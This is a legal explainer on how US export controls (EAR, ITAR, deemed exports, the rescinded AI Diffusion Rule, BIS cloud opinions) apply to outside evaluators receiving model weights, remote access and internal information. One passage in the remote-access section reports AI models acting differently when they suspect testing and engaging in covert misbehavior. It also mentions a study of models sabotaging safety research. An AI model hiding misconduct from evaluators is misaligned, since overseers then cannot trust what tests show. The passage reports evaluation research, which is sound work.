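# Export control compliance for outside evaluators of frontier AI models

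## What are export controls, and what do outside evaluators of AI models receive?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country or reach foreigners, and on what conditions. The United States applies them to weapons and to many civilian products with military uses, such as advanced chips and encryption software. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models let outside organizations, private or governmental, test them. Export controls matter for this testing because these organizations, usually called *evaluators*, often employ foreign nationals or work abroad.

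Suppose a developer in San Francisco gives three outside testers access to an unreleased model. One is a British citizen who used to be an Indian citizen and is working in the developer's office on a temporary visa. Another is a Canadian working from Toronto. The third is a Brazilian with a US green card who also works in the developer's office. Each gets a login to the model, a document about its training and an hour with the engineers who built its safeguards. Although nothing was physically shipped, the developer may have exported something to Canada and Britain and, if military rules apply, to India. It has exported nothing to Brazil. Whether any of these exports needed permission is a separate question.

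### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, administers them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the rules that sets out what they cover, defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, by any means. Emailing the training document to a tester in Toronto is therefore an export to Canada, even if the tester is American, because the exclusion for recipients who are not foreign persons covers only transfers within the United States.

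Handing the document to the British tester in San Francisco is a *deemed export* if the document contains what the EAR call "technology". The deemed export rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that computers run, but sending object code abroad is still an export.

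BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. Information outside that definition is generally not subject to the EAR. "Release" is a broad term that covers inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, as well as disclosure in conversation or writing, so an hour with the engineers could be enough. BIS defends the rule in the same FAQs on the ground that people disclose technical know-how most effectively by working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor, which is close to how some evaluators now work.

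The EAR still apply to the document after it leaves the US, because they cover US-origin items wherever they are. If the Canadian forwards the document from Toronto to a colleague in London, that is a *reexport*. If the Canadian shows it to an Australian colleague in the Toronto office, that is a deemed reexport to Australia. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains this with a similar case of a firm in one country and a worker from another. Some regular employees fall under exceptions. A person who hands over a password, knowing that it will release technology or software without a required authorization, needs the same authorization as for the item itself.

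BIS cautions that being "subject to the EAR" is different from requiring a license, which is the government's permission for a particular export. Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make in this area. To find out whether a license is necessary, the developer first looks up the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that places it on the US control list. In ECCN 3E001, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology; a D in place of the E would mean software. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) gives the example of a company whose imaginary widgets fall under 3A001. A foreign employee who helps develop them receives technology under 3E001, so the company must put 3E001, not 3A001, on its application.

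Whether an export needs a license depends on its ECCN and destination. A deemed export needs one only if sending the same technology to the recipient's country would, and a license exception (a standing permission with conditions) may remove the need to apply. So sharing a training document with a Chinese citizen might require a license even if sharing it with a Canadian in the same room would not. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99 and usually doesn't need a license. The government can also add requirements for particular products, as it did in June 2026 for two Anthropic models. Releasing technology without a required license can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

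Military items fall under a separate regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers. The ITAR cover the articles and services on the US Munitions List, along with "technical data" about them. The EAR do not apply to items under the ITAR's exclusive control, so it makes sense to check first whether the ITAR apply. The ITAR could matter to evaluators who test what models know about weapons, even though a general-purpose language model seems unlikely to be a munition. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, which defines "export" for the ITAR, performing a defense service for a foreign person is itself an export, whether it happens in the United States or abroad. The Energy Department has its own rules on technology for producing special nuclear materials, which could matter to anyone who tests a model on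 nuclear questions.

### How each regime determines nationality

The British tester is British under the EAR and both British and Indian under the ITAR.

Under the EAR, BIS classifies a recipient by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. This person counts as a UK recipient even when visiting Germany or arriving in the United States, as long as the UK residency lasts. The same is true if they become a British citizen, even if they keep their Indian passport. If a person's status is uncertain, for instance because of involvement with a missile program, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

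Under the ITAR, a release to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to every country where they have permanent residency. Boston College's guide *Key Definitions* presents this test alongside the EAR's. The difference is largest for people who have left a country to which the United States will not send arms. Someone who emigrated from China as a child and became Canadian is treated as Canadian under the EAR but as both Chinese and Canadian under the ITAR. An evaluator that records only its employees' current passports therefore cannot apply the ITAR test. It may also get the EAR test wrong for anyone with two passports, because that test depends on which citizenship came later.

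A Brazilian with a green card is not a foreign person under either regime, because both follow distinctions drawn in immigration law. Under the ITAR, the eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person* excludes lawful permanent residents and "protected individuals", a term from an immigration statute that covers US citizens, refugees and people with asylum. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) uses the same groups to define a "U.S. person". BIS applies the same distinction under the EAR. When a worker with a deemed export license gets a green card, the employer no longer needs the license, so BIS ends the employer's yearly reporting. Only US permanent residency has this effect. Permanent residency in Britain or Canada changes only which country the release counts as an export to.

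Organizations are also classed as US or foreign persons. A nonprofit incorporated in the United States is a US person even if half its staff are foreign persons, and a foreign government agency is a foreign person. A developer that signs a contract with an American evaluator therefore knows the organization's status, but not the status of the people who will do the testing.

### Who the evaluators are

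METR is an American nonprofit that studies how far AI agents can act on their own and how well companies monitor them. In August 2026, it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. Apollo Research, which began in London, specializes in detecting deception by AI models. SecureBio works on biological risks. Faculty, which also began in London, is now the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

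Two evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several American companies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The institute is a foreign person because it is part of a foreign government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a US person and is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS.

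Evaluators used to work mostly from outside the company, testing a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against that practice because some of the worst failures may occur while a company is still using a model internally, and because many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the final model cannot reveal.

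In autumn 2026 two developers began to bring evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), from September 18, announced that Faculty would lead Accenture's work, with access "comparable to an employee's", and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a METR team had started with "employee-like" access and that SecureBio was also serving as an evaluator. The six METR team members work in company offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported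 that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes the internal workings of models). These arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive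 than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but also found the access much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Embedding brings evaluators to the information, which should mean fewer ordinary exports and more deemed ones, because a foreign evaluator who opens a file in San Francisco sends nothing across a border but may still receive a release. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee in advance and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's published terms do not mention nationality, but the approval stage would be an obvious time for a developer to ask about it and to write any limits into a technology control plan (its procedures for who may access controlled information).

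### Model weights

Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on, so developers guard weights more closely than almost anything else.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides useful terms for what evaluators receive. With *black-box* access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. *White-box* access is full access, including access to the model's internal activations and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

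An evaluator can have substantial white-box access without possessing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues point to interfaces through which evaluators can use some white-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's machines. OpenAI's arrangements are ambiguous about whether evaluators receive the weights. Its statement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lists "model checkpoints" (saved copies of the weights from different moments in training) among the resources that assessors may access. For METR, however, the access is for *sampling* checkpoints, which means running them and reading the outputs. A lawyer would want to know whether a contract provides a copy of the weights or only remote use of the model, because a file on the evaluator's own computer in London is a much clearer case of an export than a session on a computer in California.

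### Remote access

Most evaluators use a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The sessions can be short. In 2026, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) on two of those days.

Evaluators want more access than this because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages where o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Researchers can't run this experiment with black-box access. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss its awareness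 of testing. When Anthropic examined the internal activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%.

Apollo Research therefore asks for raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also says outside evaluators should by default get the same kind of access that a company's own testers relied on. The numbers are good evidence that black-box tests can mislead, at least for deception. They are weaker evidence that every evaluator needs the whole list, since a team that tests a model's knowledge of virology may need much less.

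Deeper access also makes the export question harder. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities the model returns. Remote use then gives the evaluator information about how the developer built the model. Versions without safeguards raise a different problem, because they will answer dangerous questions. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses, the UK institute used a version with protections against cyberattacks deliberately switched off.

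### Inside information about training and safeguards

An evaluator that wants to check a company's safety claims needs information it can't get by questioning the model. When METR reviewed a 2025 pilot risk report by Anthropic, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. OpenAI's list for its embedded assessors goes further and includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible.

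The deemed export rule fits this material better than it fits anything else an evaluator receives, because it covers technology and source code, and spoken exchanges count. Much of the material may still fall outside the rule. An account of how a company's safety committee makes decisions is hardly information for developing or producing an item, but the code for a training run could well be. A single interview can cover both within a few minutes.

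Charnock and colleagues combine information with model access in three levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update to an existing model.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capabilities.
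- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step-change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

The time allowed is measured separately, from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The levels are a sensible shorthand for negotiating a test, but they combine too many things to be used for export control, since an evaluator with AL1 access to the model could still read a document that needs a license.

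### Answers and reports

Testing also produces model answers, transcripts of the model's behavior, and the evaluator's drafts and reports. Some of this text is sensitive regardless of whether the model itself is controlled. If a model without safeguards explains how to make a controlled weapon component, the explanation may itself be controlled technology or technical data, and letting a foreign colleague read the transcript may count as a release.

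Published information is generally not subject to the EAR, but a draft is not yet published, and some findings never will be. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learned in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. These terms are contractual, so an evaluator can meet all of them, and have the developer's approval for its report, and still need an export license from the government.

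| What the evaluator receives | Typical form | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy of the model on the evaluator's own computers | Do the weights have an ECCN that requires a license for the recipient's country? |
| Remote access | A login to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, sometimes with activations or fine-tuning | Is using the model an export at all, and does deeper access change the answer? |
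| Inside information about training and safeguards | Documents, source code, interviews with staff | Is it controlled technology or source code, and does any foreign person on the team need a license to receive it? |
| Answers and reports | Transcripts, drafts, unredacted findings | Does the text itself contain controlled technology or ITAR technical data, and who may read it before publication? |

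## Does a developer need a license to send model weights to an evaluator?

As of December 2026, a developer usually does not need a license to send model weights to an evaluator, provided that nothing about the recipient, the destination or the purpose triggers a restriction. No entry on the US control list now names model weights. BIS created one that did, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025, but never enforced it and removed it on November 19, 2026. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

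The 2025 rule is still worth understanding because it is the most detailed control on weights that the United States has written, so a future rule might resemble it, and because some transfers made while it was part of the regulations technically violated it.

### What the 2025 rule required

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. BIS reasoned that the weights are the valuable part of a model because its architecture and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. A thief can also copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. BIS therefore wanted the most advanced American weights exported only to places with strict security.

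ECCN 4E091 applied to *closed-weight* models, whose weights the developer has not published, if their training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations. That many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. So was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). The law firm knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, so the second exemption made little difference at first, but it would have exempted more closed models as open ones improved. An evaluator can't count a model's training operations from outside, so it would have had to ask the developer whether a model was covered.

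Sending covered weights to any country, including close allies, required a license. The only way to avoid an individual application was a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). There was no exception for safety testing. BIS expected slower diffusion to allow more time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop mitigations, but a foreign evaluator that wanted to help with that work had to qualify like any other recipient.

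AIA depended on a list of favored countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Singapore, India, Switzerland and much of the European Union were not on it.

For weights, where the recipient had its headquarters mattered much more than where it was located. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the codified text as it stood in August 2026, allowed transfers to an organization if it or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in a favored country. The recipient could be anywhere except Macau and the countries in "Country Group D:5", which are under a US arms embargo and include China. The exception would therefore have covered a London evaluator's office in Singapore but not a Singaporean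 institute's branch in London.

The recipient also had to store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security guidelines, on chip and data protection, AI-specific cybersecurity, and personnel vetting. BIS had written these guidelines for companies that run large data centers, and they would probably have been the hardest condition for a small nonprofit to meet. The compliance date for them was January 15, 2026, eight months later than for most of the rule. The codified text required a signed certificate only from recipients of chips and other hardware, although King & Spalding describes it as a requirement for recipients of weights too.

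An evaluator that didn't qualify for AIA could apply for a license, but BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial if the evaluator or its ultimate parent were headquartered outside the favored countries.

The rule was less strict about an evaluator's own staff. According to King & Spalding, the license requirement did not apply to disclosures of technology or source code to foreign nationals who were permanent, regular employees of an organization headquartered in a favored country. Disclosure to an Indian engineer on the permanent staff of an American or British evaluator would therefore not have needed a separate license, though disclosure to a short-term contractor might have. BIS's June 2026 letter was much stricter, initially covering even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

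BIS also extended its jurisdiction to some models made abroad. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* includes a "foreign direct product" rule for weights. Rules of this type bring a foreign-made item under US law because of the American technology used to make it. This one covered weights above the threshold if the developer produced them on advanced chips that were themselves subject to the EAR. A French company training a model above the threshold in Paris on such chips would have needed US permission to send its weights to an evaluator in Singapore.

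King & Spalding add that this included weights modified abroad by fine-tuning or by quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision so that the model runs on less hardware), both of which evaluators do. A London team that fine-tuned a model to test what it could do without safeguards would have created new weights that were still under US control. Having made the weights itself would not have entitled the team to share them freely.

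BIS deliberately added no restrictions in the rule on remote access through applications and programming interfaces, as it notes in the preamble. This does not settle whether such access is an export under other rules.

### How the rule ended

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

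Commerce issued a press release about rescinding the rule, but a press release can't remove a regulation from the Code of Federal Regulations, and nothing else did so for eighteen months. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, examined the effect of the press release. One version of the release used the word "announced" for the rescission, and the other used "initiated". Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code until it finished.

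GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion. GAO answered that Commerce was not setting priorities among cases but treating the whole rule as already rescinded, which changed the position of everyone subject to it. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore "remains legally in effect", GAO wrote on May 12, 2026.

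That stopped being true on November 19, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the document is about chips and foreign data centers. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," which affects text searches of the document.

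Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS removed ECCN 4E091. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), from an investor newsletter, lists the other removed provisions that concerned weights: the worldwide license requirement, the AIA exception, the foreign direct product rule, a warning to cloud companies about customers who train covered models, and the EAR's definition of "model weights". The provisions that remain from 2025 concern chips.

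The November rule is an *interim final rule*, which means it already applies, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise it. BIS seems unlikely to restore 4E091 in a revision, because the administration has firmly rejected it.

### Transfers made while the rule was unenforced

From May 15, 2025, to November 18, 2026, a developer that sent covered weights abroad without a license or a valid exception violated a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. Some evaluators may still hold weights they received during that period.

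After GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule, for two reasons. First, violations of the export control statute have a five-year limitation period, so a transfer from early November 2026 would remain open to enforcement until November 2031, well into another administration. Second, General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids people to store, use, pass on or otherwise deal with an item when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. It could therefore apply to an evaluator that did nothing wrong when it received the weights but later learned that the developer had needed a license.

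The risk of enforcement looks small. Pillsbury noted that companies could argue that they had relied on the press release, and BIS has since repeated in a formal rule that it never enforced the 2025 rule. It would be strange for BIS to bring a case now. Still, a promise not to enforce is weaker than a license, because it makes punishment less likely without authorizing the transfer.

The November rule gives some reason not to rely too heavily on informal assurances. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS used the rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data center deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access to chips. Those assertions don't concern evaluators, but they show BIS revisiting legal questions that companies had thought settled.

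An evaluator that holds weights from this period would be wise to keep a dated record of who sent them, where it stored them, and why both sides believed the transfer was permissible. If the weights are no longer useful, it could ask the developer whether to delete them and record the answer. Deleting them without a record would be worse than doing nothing, since the evaluator might later need to show what happened.

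### What can still require a license

Now that 4E091 has been removed, the weights of a general-purpose model are presumably EAR99 (subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List). But if a company trained a specialist model on controlled missile designs, for example, the weights might contain ITAR technical data or technology that falls under another entry. Those controls would apply regardless of the model's size or the removal of 4E091.

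It is also unclear whether weights are software or technology. The E in 4E091 marked them as technology, but the preamble to the same rule described AI models as "software programs". The classification affects deemed exports because the deemed export rule excludes object code. Giving a copy of the weights to a British tester in San Francisco is a deemed export to Britain if weights are technology, but not if they are more like object code. This makes little practical difference while weights need no license for most destinations, but it would matter a great deal if BIS controlled them again.

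EAR99 items can still need a license because of the parties, the purpose or the destination.

Exports to foreign organizations on the BIS Entity List need a license, and for many of them this includes exports of EAR99 items. The Treasury Department also keeps lists of people and organizations with whom Americans generally may not do business. A developer should check whether the evaluator, or any subcontractor or cloud company that will hold the weights, is on any of these lists.

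In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on certain listed organizations to companies in which they own at least half, but then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. Unless BIS extends it again, a developer will also need to check who owns the evaluator after that date, not just the evaluator's own name.

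**Prohibited uses.** The EAR require a license for any item that an exporter knows will go toward nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, with some variation by country. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so not asking is no defense. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is not a biological weapons program, but a contract that states the test's purpose precisely will be more useful to the developer than one that mentions only "biological research".

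Similar controls cover exports for military intelligence use in countries that include China and Russia. They matter here mainly because they let BIS tell a company that particular exports need a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to such a use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this power as one of the two legal grounds that the Commerce Department gave in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Neither ground was ECCN 4E091, which was still in the Code at the time. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from the control list alone that weights can be sent without a license. It has to ask the developer whether BIS has sent a letter about the model.

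Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could eventually replace such letters with a published control, using a temporary category (ECCN 0Y521) for items not yet on the main list. Developers and evaluators would at least know which technical characteristics triggered the requirement, which they can't learn from a letter to one company.

Sending weights to a country under a broad embargo, such as Iran or North Korea, generally requires a license, even if the weights are EAR99. This applies to American evaluators too. An employee who takes a laptop with the weights to such a country has exported them, even if nobody else opens the file.

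### Published weights

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes "published" technology and software from the regulations. Material is published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a public website. If a developer has put a model's weights online for anyone to download, it doesn't need a license under the EAR to send the same file to an evaluator, though sanctions may still restrict dealings with particular people.

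It is less clear whether weights that are only partly open count as published. Some developers require users to apply before downloading, or forbid them to redistribute the files. Limits on commercial use seem compatible with publication, because they don't stop anyone from sharing the files. Screening applicants and banning redistribution look much more like the restrictions that prevent material from counting as published.

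The most valuable tests take place before release, when even a future open-weight model is still unpublished. The exclusion does cover some material that researchers share before publication, such as a manuscript or dataset they send to reviewers or to people doing fundamental research, as long as they intend to make it public. A developer could argue that weights it is about to release belong in this group, but relying on that argument for a model that otherwise needed a license would be risky, since companies change their release plans, sometimes because of what the evaluators find.

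Modified copies also need separate treatment. If an evaluator fine-tunes a published model to remove its safeguards and keeps the result private, the new weights are unpublished even though the original weights remain published.

### Encrypted transfers

Files cross borders in ways that neither the sender nor the recipient chooses. An email from San Francisco to London may pass through several countries, and a cloud company may keep a backup in another. Section 734.18 of the EAR deals with this by excluding some encrypted transfers and storage from the definition of an export. The sender has to meet four conditions:

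- The technology or software is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it. It must stay encrypted from the sender, or the sender's security boundary within one country, to the intended recipient or the recipient's own in-country boundary, and no third party may receive the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets the US government standard known as FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with key management that follows federal guidance, or is at least equally effective.
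- Nobody intentionally stores the file in Russia or a country in Group D:5. Data merely passing over the internet does not count as stored.

Encrypting the weights is useful for transport and backups, but it doesn't remove a license requirement for the recipient. If the weights need a license for Singapore, a developer can't avoid it by sending an encrypted copy there and supplying the key separately. Once the recipient decrypts the file, the developer has released the contents and needs the same authorization as if it had sent them unencrypted.

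The provision also does not help much with running a model. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an encrypted file stored on a server in a third country becomes readable there once the evaluator starts a test. Some chips keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, which makes theft harder, but the processor still decrypts it in that country. Without advice from BIS, it would be optimistic to assume that using such chips meets the provision's conditions.

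Ordinary downloads have no such protection. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS has long treated making software available for download outside the United States as an export. A developer should treat giving someone in London a working download link for model weights the same way as emailing them the weights.

### A worked example: London, Singapore and a rented server in Malaysia

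Suppose a San Francisco developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and no open-weight model is as powerful. The developer sends copies of the weights to a nonprofit headquartered in London and a research institute headquartered in Singapore. Neither has enough computing power of its own, so each rents a server in Malaysia and runs the model there.

Under the 2025 rule as written, both transfers from San Francisco needed authorization. The London nonprofit could use AIA because the United Kingdom was a favored country, but from January 2026 only if the nonprofit's storage met the security guidelines. The Singaporean institute could not use AIA, so the developer would have had to apply for a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

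The London nonprofit makes a reexport when it copies the weights to Malaysia. AIA could cover this too, since the nonprofit is still the recipient and Malaysia is not in Group D:5, but the Malaysian data center would have to meet the guidelines. If the cloud company is headquartered in Malaysia and its staff can read the weights, BIS could reasonably have treated it as a second recipient that didn't qualify. The safest arrangement would have been a cloud provider from a favored country, with encryption keys that only the nonprofit held, but the data center would still have had to meet the guidelines.

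In December 2026, none of these transfers needs a license merely because of what the weights are. The developer still has to check the recipients, the cloud company and the purpose of the test, and confirm that no BIS letter covers the model. If copies in London or Singapore are then sent to Malaysia, UK or Singapore export law may also apply.

| Transfer | 2025 rule as written | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
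| San Francisco to the London nonprofit | Allowed under AIA if storage meets the security guidelines; otherwise a license | No license because of the weights themselves; check the parties, the purpose and any BIS letter |
| San Francisco to the Singaporean institute | License required, with a presumption of denial | The same checks |
| London nonprofit to the Malaysian server | Probably allowed under AIA if the data center meets the guidelines and the cloud company can't read the weights | The same checks, including the cloud company, plus UK law |
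| Singaporean institute to the Malaysian server | Only if a license covers it | The same checks, including the cloud company, plus Singaporean law |

Separate export rules cover the chips in the Malaysian server. Under the November 2026 rule, sending advanced chips to Malaysia requires a license unless the recipient is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, and the exporter must report such shipments. Another control applies to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other Group D:5 countries. The chip exporter and the data center are mainly responsible for meeting these requirements, but the cloud company may well ask both evaluators where their headquarters are and who owns them.

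## Is using a model over the internet an export?

Using a model over the internet is probably not an export under the interpretation that BIS has published since 2009. A foreign tester who sends prompts to a model on a server in California gets answers but no copy of the model, so under that interpretation the developer has exported nothing. Most evaluators use models this way. The interpretation has looked less secure since June 2026, when the Commerce Department treated access to two Anthropic models as an export.

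### The BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

BIS set out its view in three advisory opinions, which are letters that answer questions about particular facts. BIS (2009) dealt with companies that rent out computing capacity for customers to store data or run programs. BIS concluded that the EAR do not cover this service if the provider transfers no software or technology, because the provider then doesn't ship or transmit anything to the customer. The provider therefore doesn't have to ask about customers' nationality. It is also not the exporter when a customer exports data stored or generated on the provider's machines.

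BIS still counts it as an export when the provider sends the customer software that isn't publicly available. Unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting on how to use the service are also subject to the EAR. Separately, even when Americans export nothing, section 744.6 of the EAR requires them to get a license for any service that they know will directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. Treasury sanctions can also prohibit a service.

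In its 2011 opinion, BIS said that a cloud provider doesn't need deemed export licenses for foreign network administrators who may see customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) criticized BIS for taking on cloud computing a second time with "no clear victor". Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) pointed out that the first two opinions put the burden of compliance on the user. In a hosted test the evaluator is the user, so an evaluator that uploads controlled technology can't assume that the cloud company will handle the export question.

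The third opinion covers the situation closest to a hosted AI model. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns an online store whose customers use programs in the cloud without downloading them. The requester asked whether certain foreign government customers would need a license to use restricted encryption software this way. BIS found no basis for a license requirement, because the customer only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without saying when.

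BIS applied the same reasoning to servers abroad. Putting the software on a foreign server is an export, but a government customer who uses it there does not cause a reexport. By this logic, a developer that runs its model in a Malaysian data center exports the weights to Malaysia, but does not export them again to each tester who logs in.

The distinction between using software and receiving it makes practical sense, because someone with a copy can study it, alter it and pass it on, and nobody can take it back. A remote user keeps only the outputs when the provider closes the account. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the conditions that BIS has historically applied: the foreign user can't download the software, and receives no code, license key or controlled technology.

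Lawyers came to rely on these letters. DeButts (2014) wrote that the third one completed the guidance for companies that offer hosted software to customers abroad. According to Mayer Brown, all three were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and internal access

**Sending prompts** fits the 2014 opinion well, because the tester sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on the server. The developer may still export something else during the test, such as an unpublished program for running prompts in bulk or an engineer's advice, given on a call, about getting the best performance from the model. Those items would be subject to the EAR, although most would probably be EAR99 and need no license for London or Toronto. An answer can also contain controlled information, which is a separate problem from access.

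**Fine-tuning a hosted model.** The evaluator uploads training examples, the developer's computers adjust the weights, and the evaluator tests the altered model through the same interface. If the new weights stay on the server, the evaluator has again sent data for processing and received only outputs, so the traditional answer should hold, though with less certainty. The 2009 opinion assumed that customers ran predetermined programs and that the provider could not see what they were running. A developer that hosts fine-tuning supplies the model itself and may well advise on the training, and that advice could count as technical assistance.

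The answer changes if the evaluator downloads the result of fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file, often called an adapter. Sending that file to London is an export, even though the file is useless without the original model. The developer would also struggle to rely on what BIS said in 2009 about customers' data, because the developer owns the underlying model and decides whether the evaluator may download anything.

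BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* included a warning to cloud companies, since removed, about this kind of service. BIS listed helping certain foreign-headquartered customers train a covered model as a "red flag", meaning a sign that a company should investigate further. Calling the training service a red flag is weaker than saying it was itself an export.

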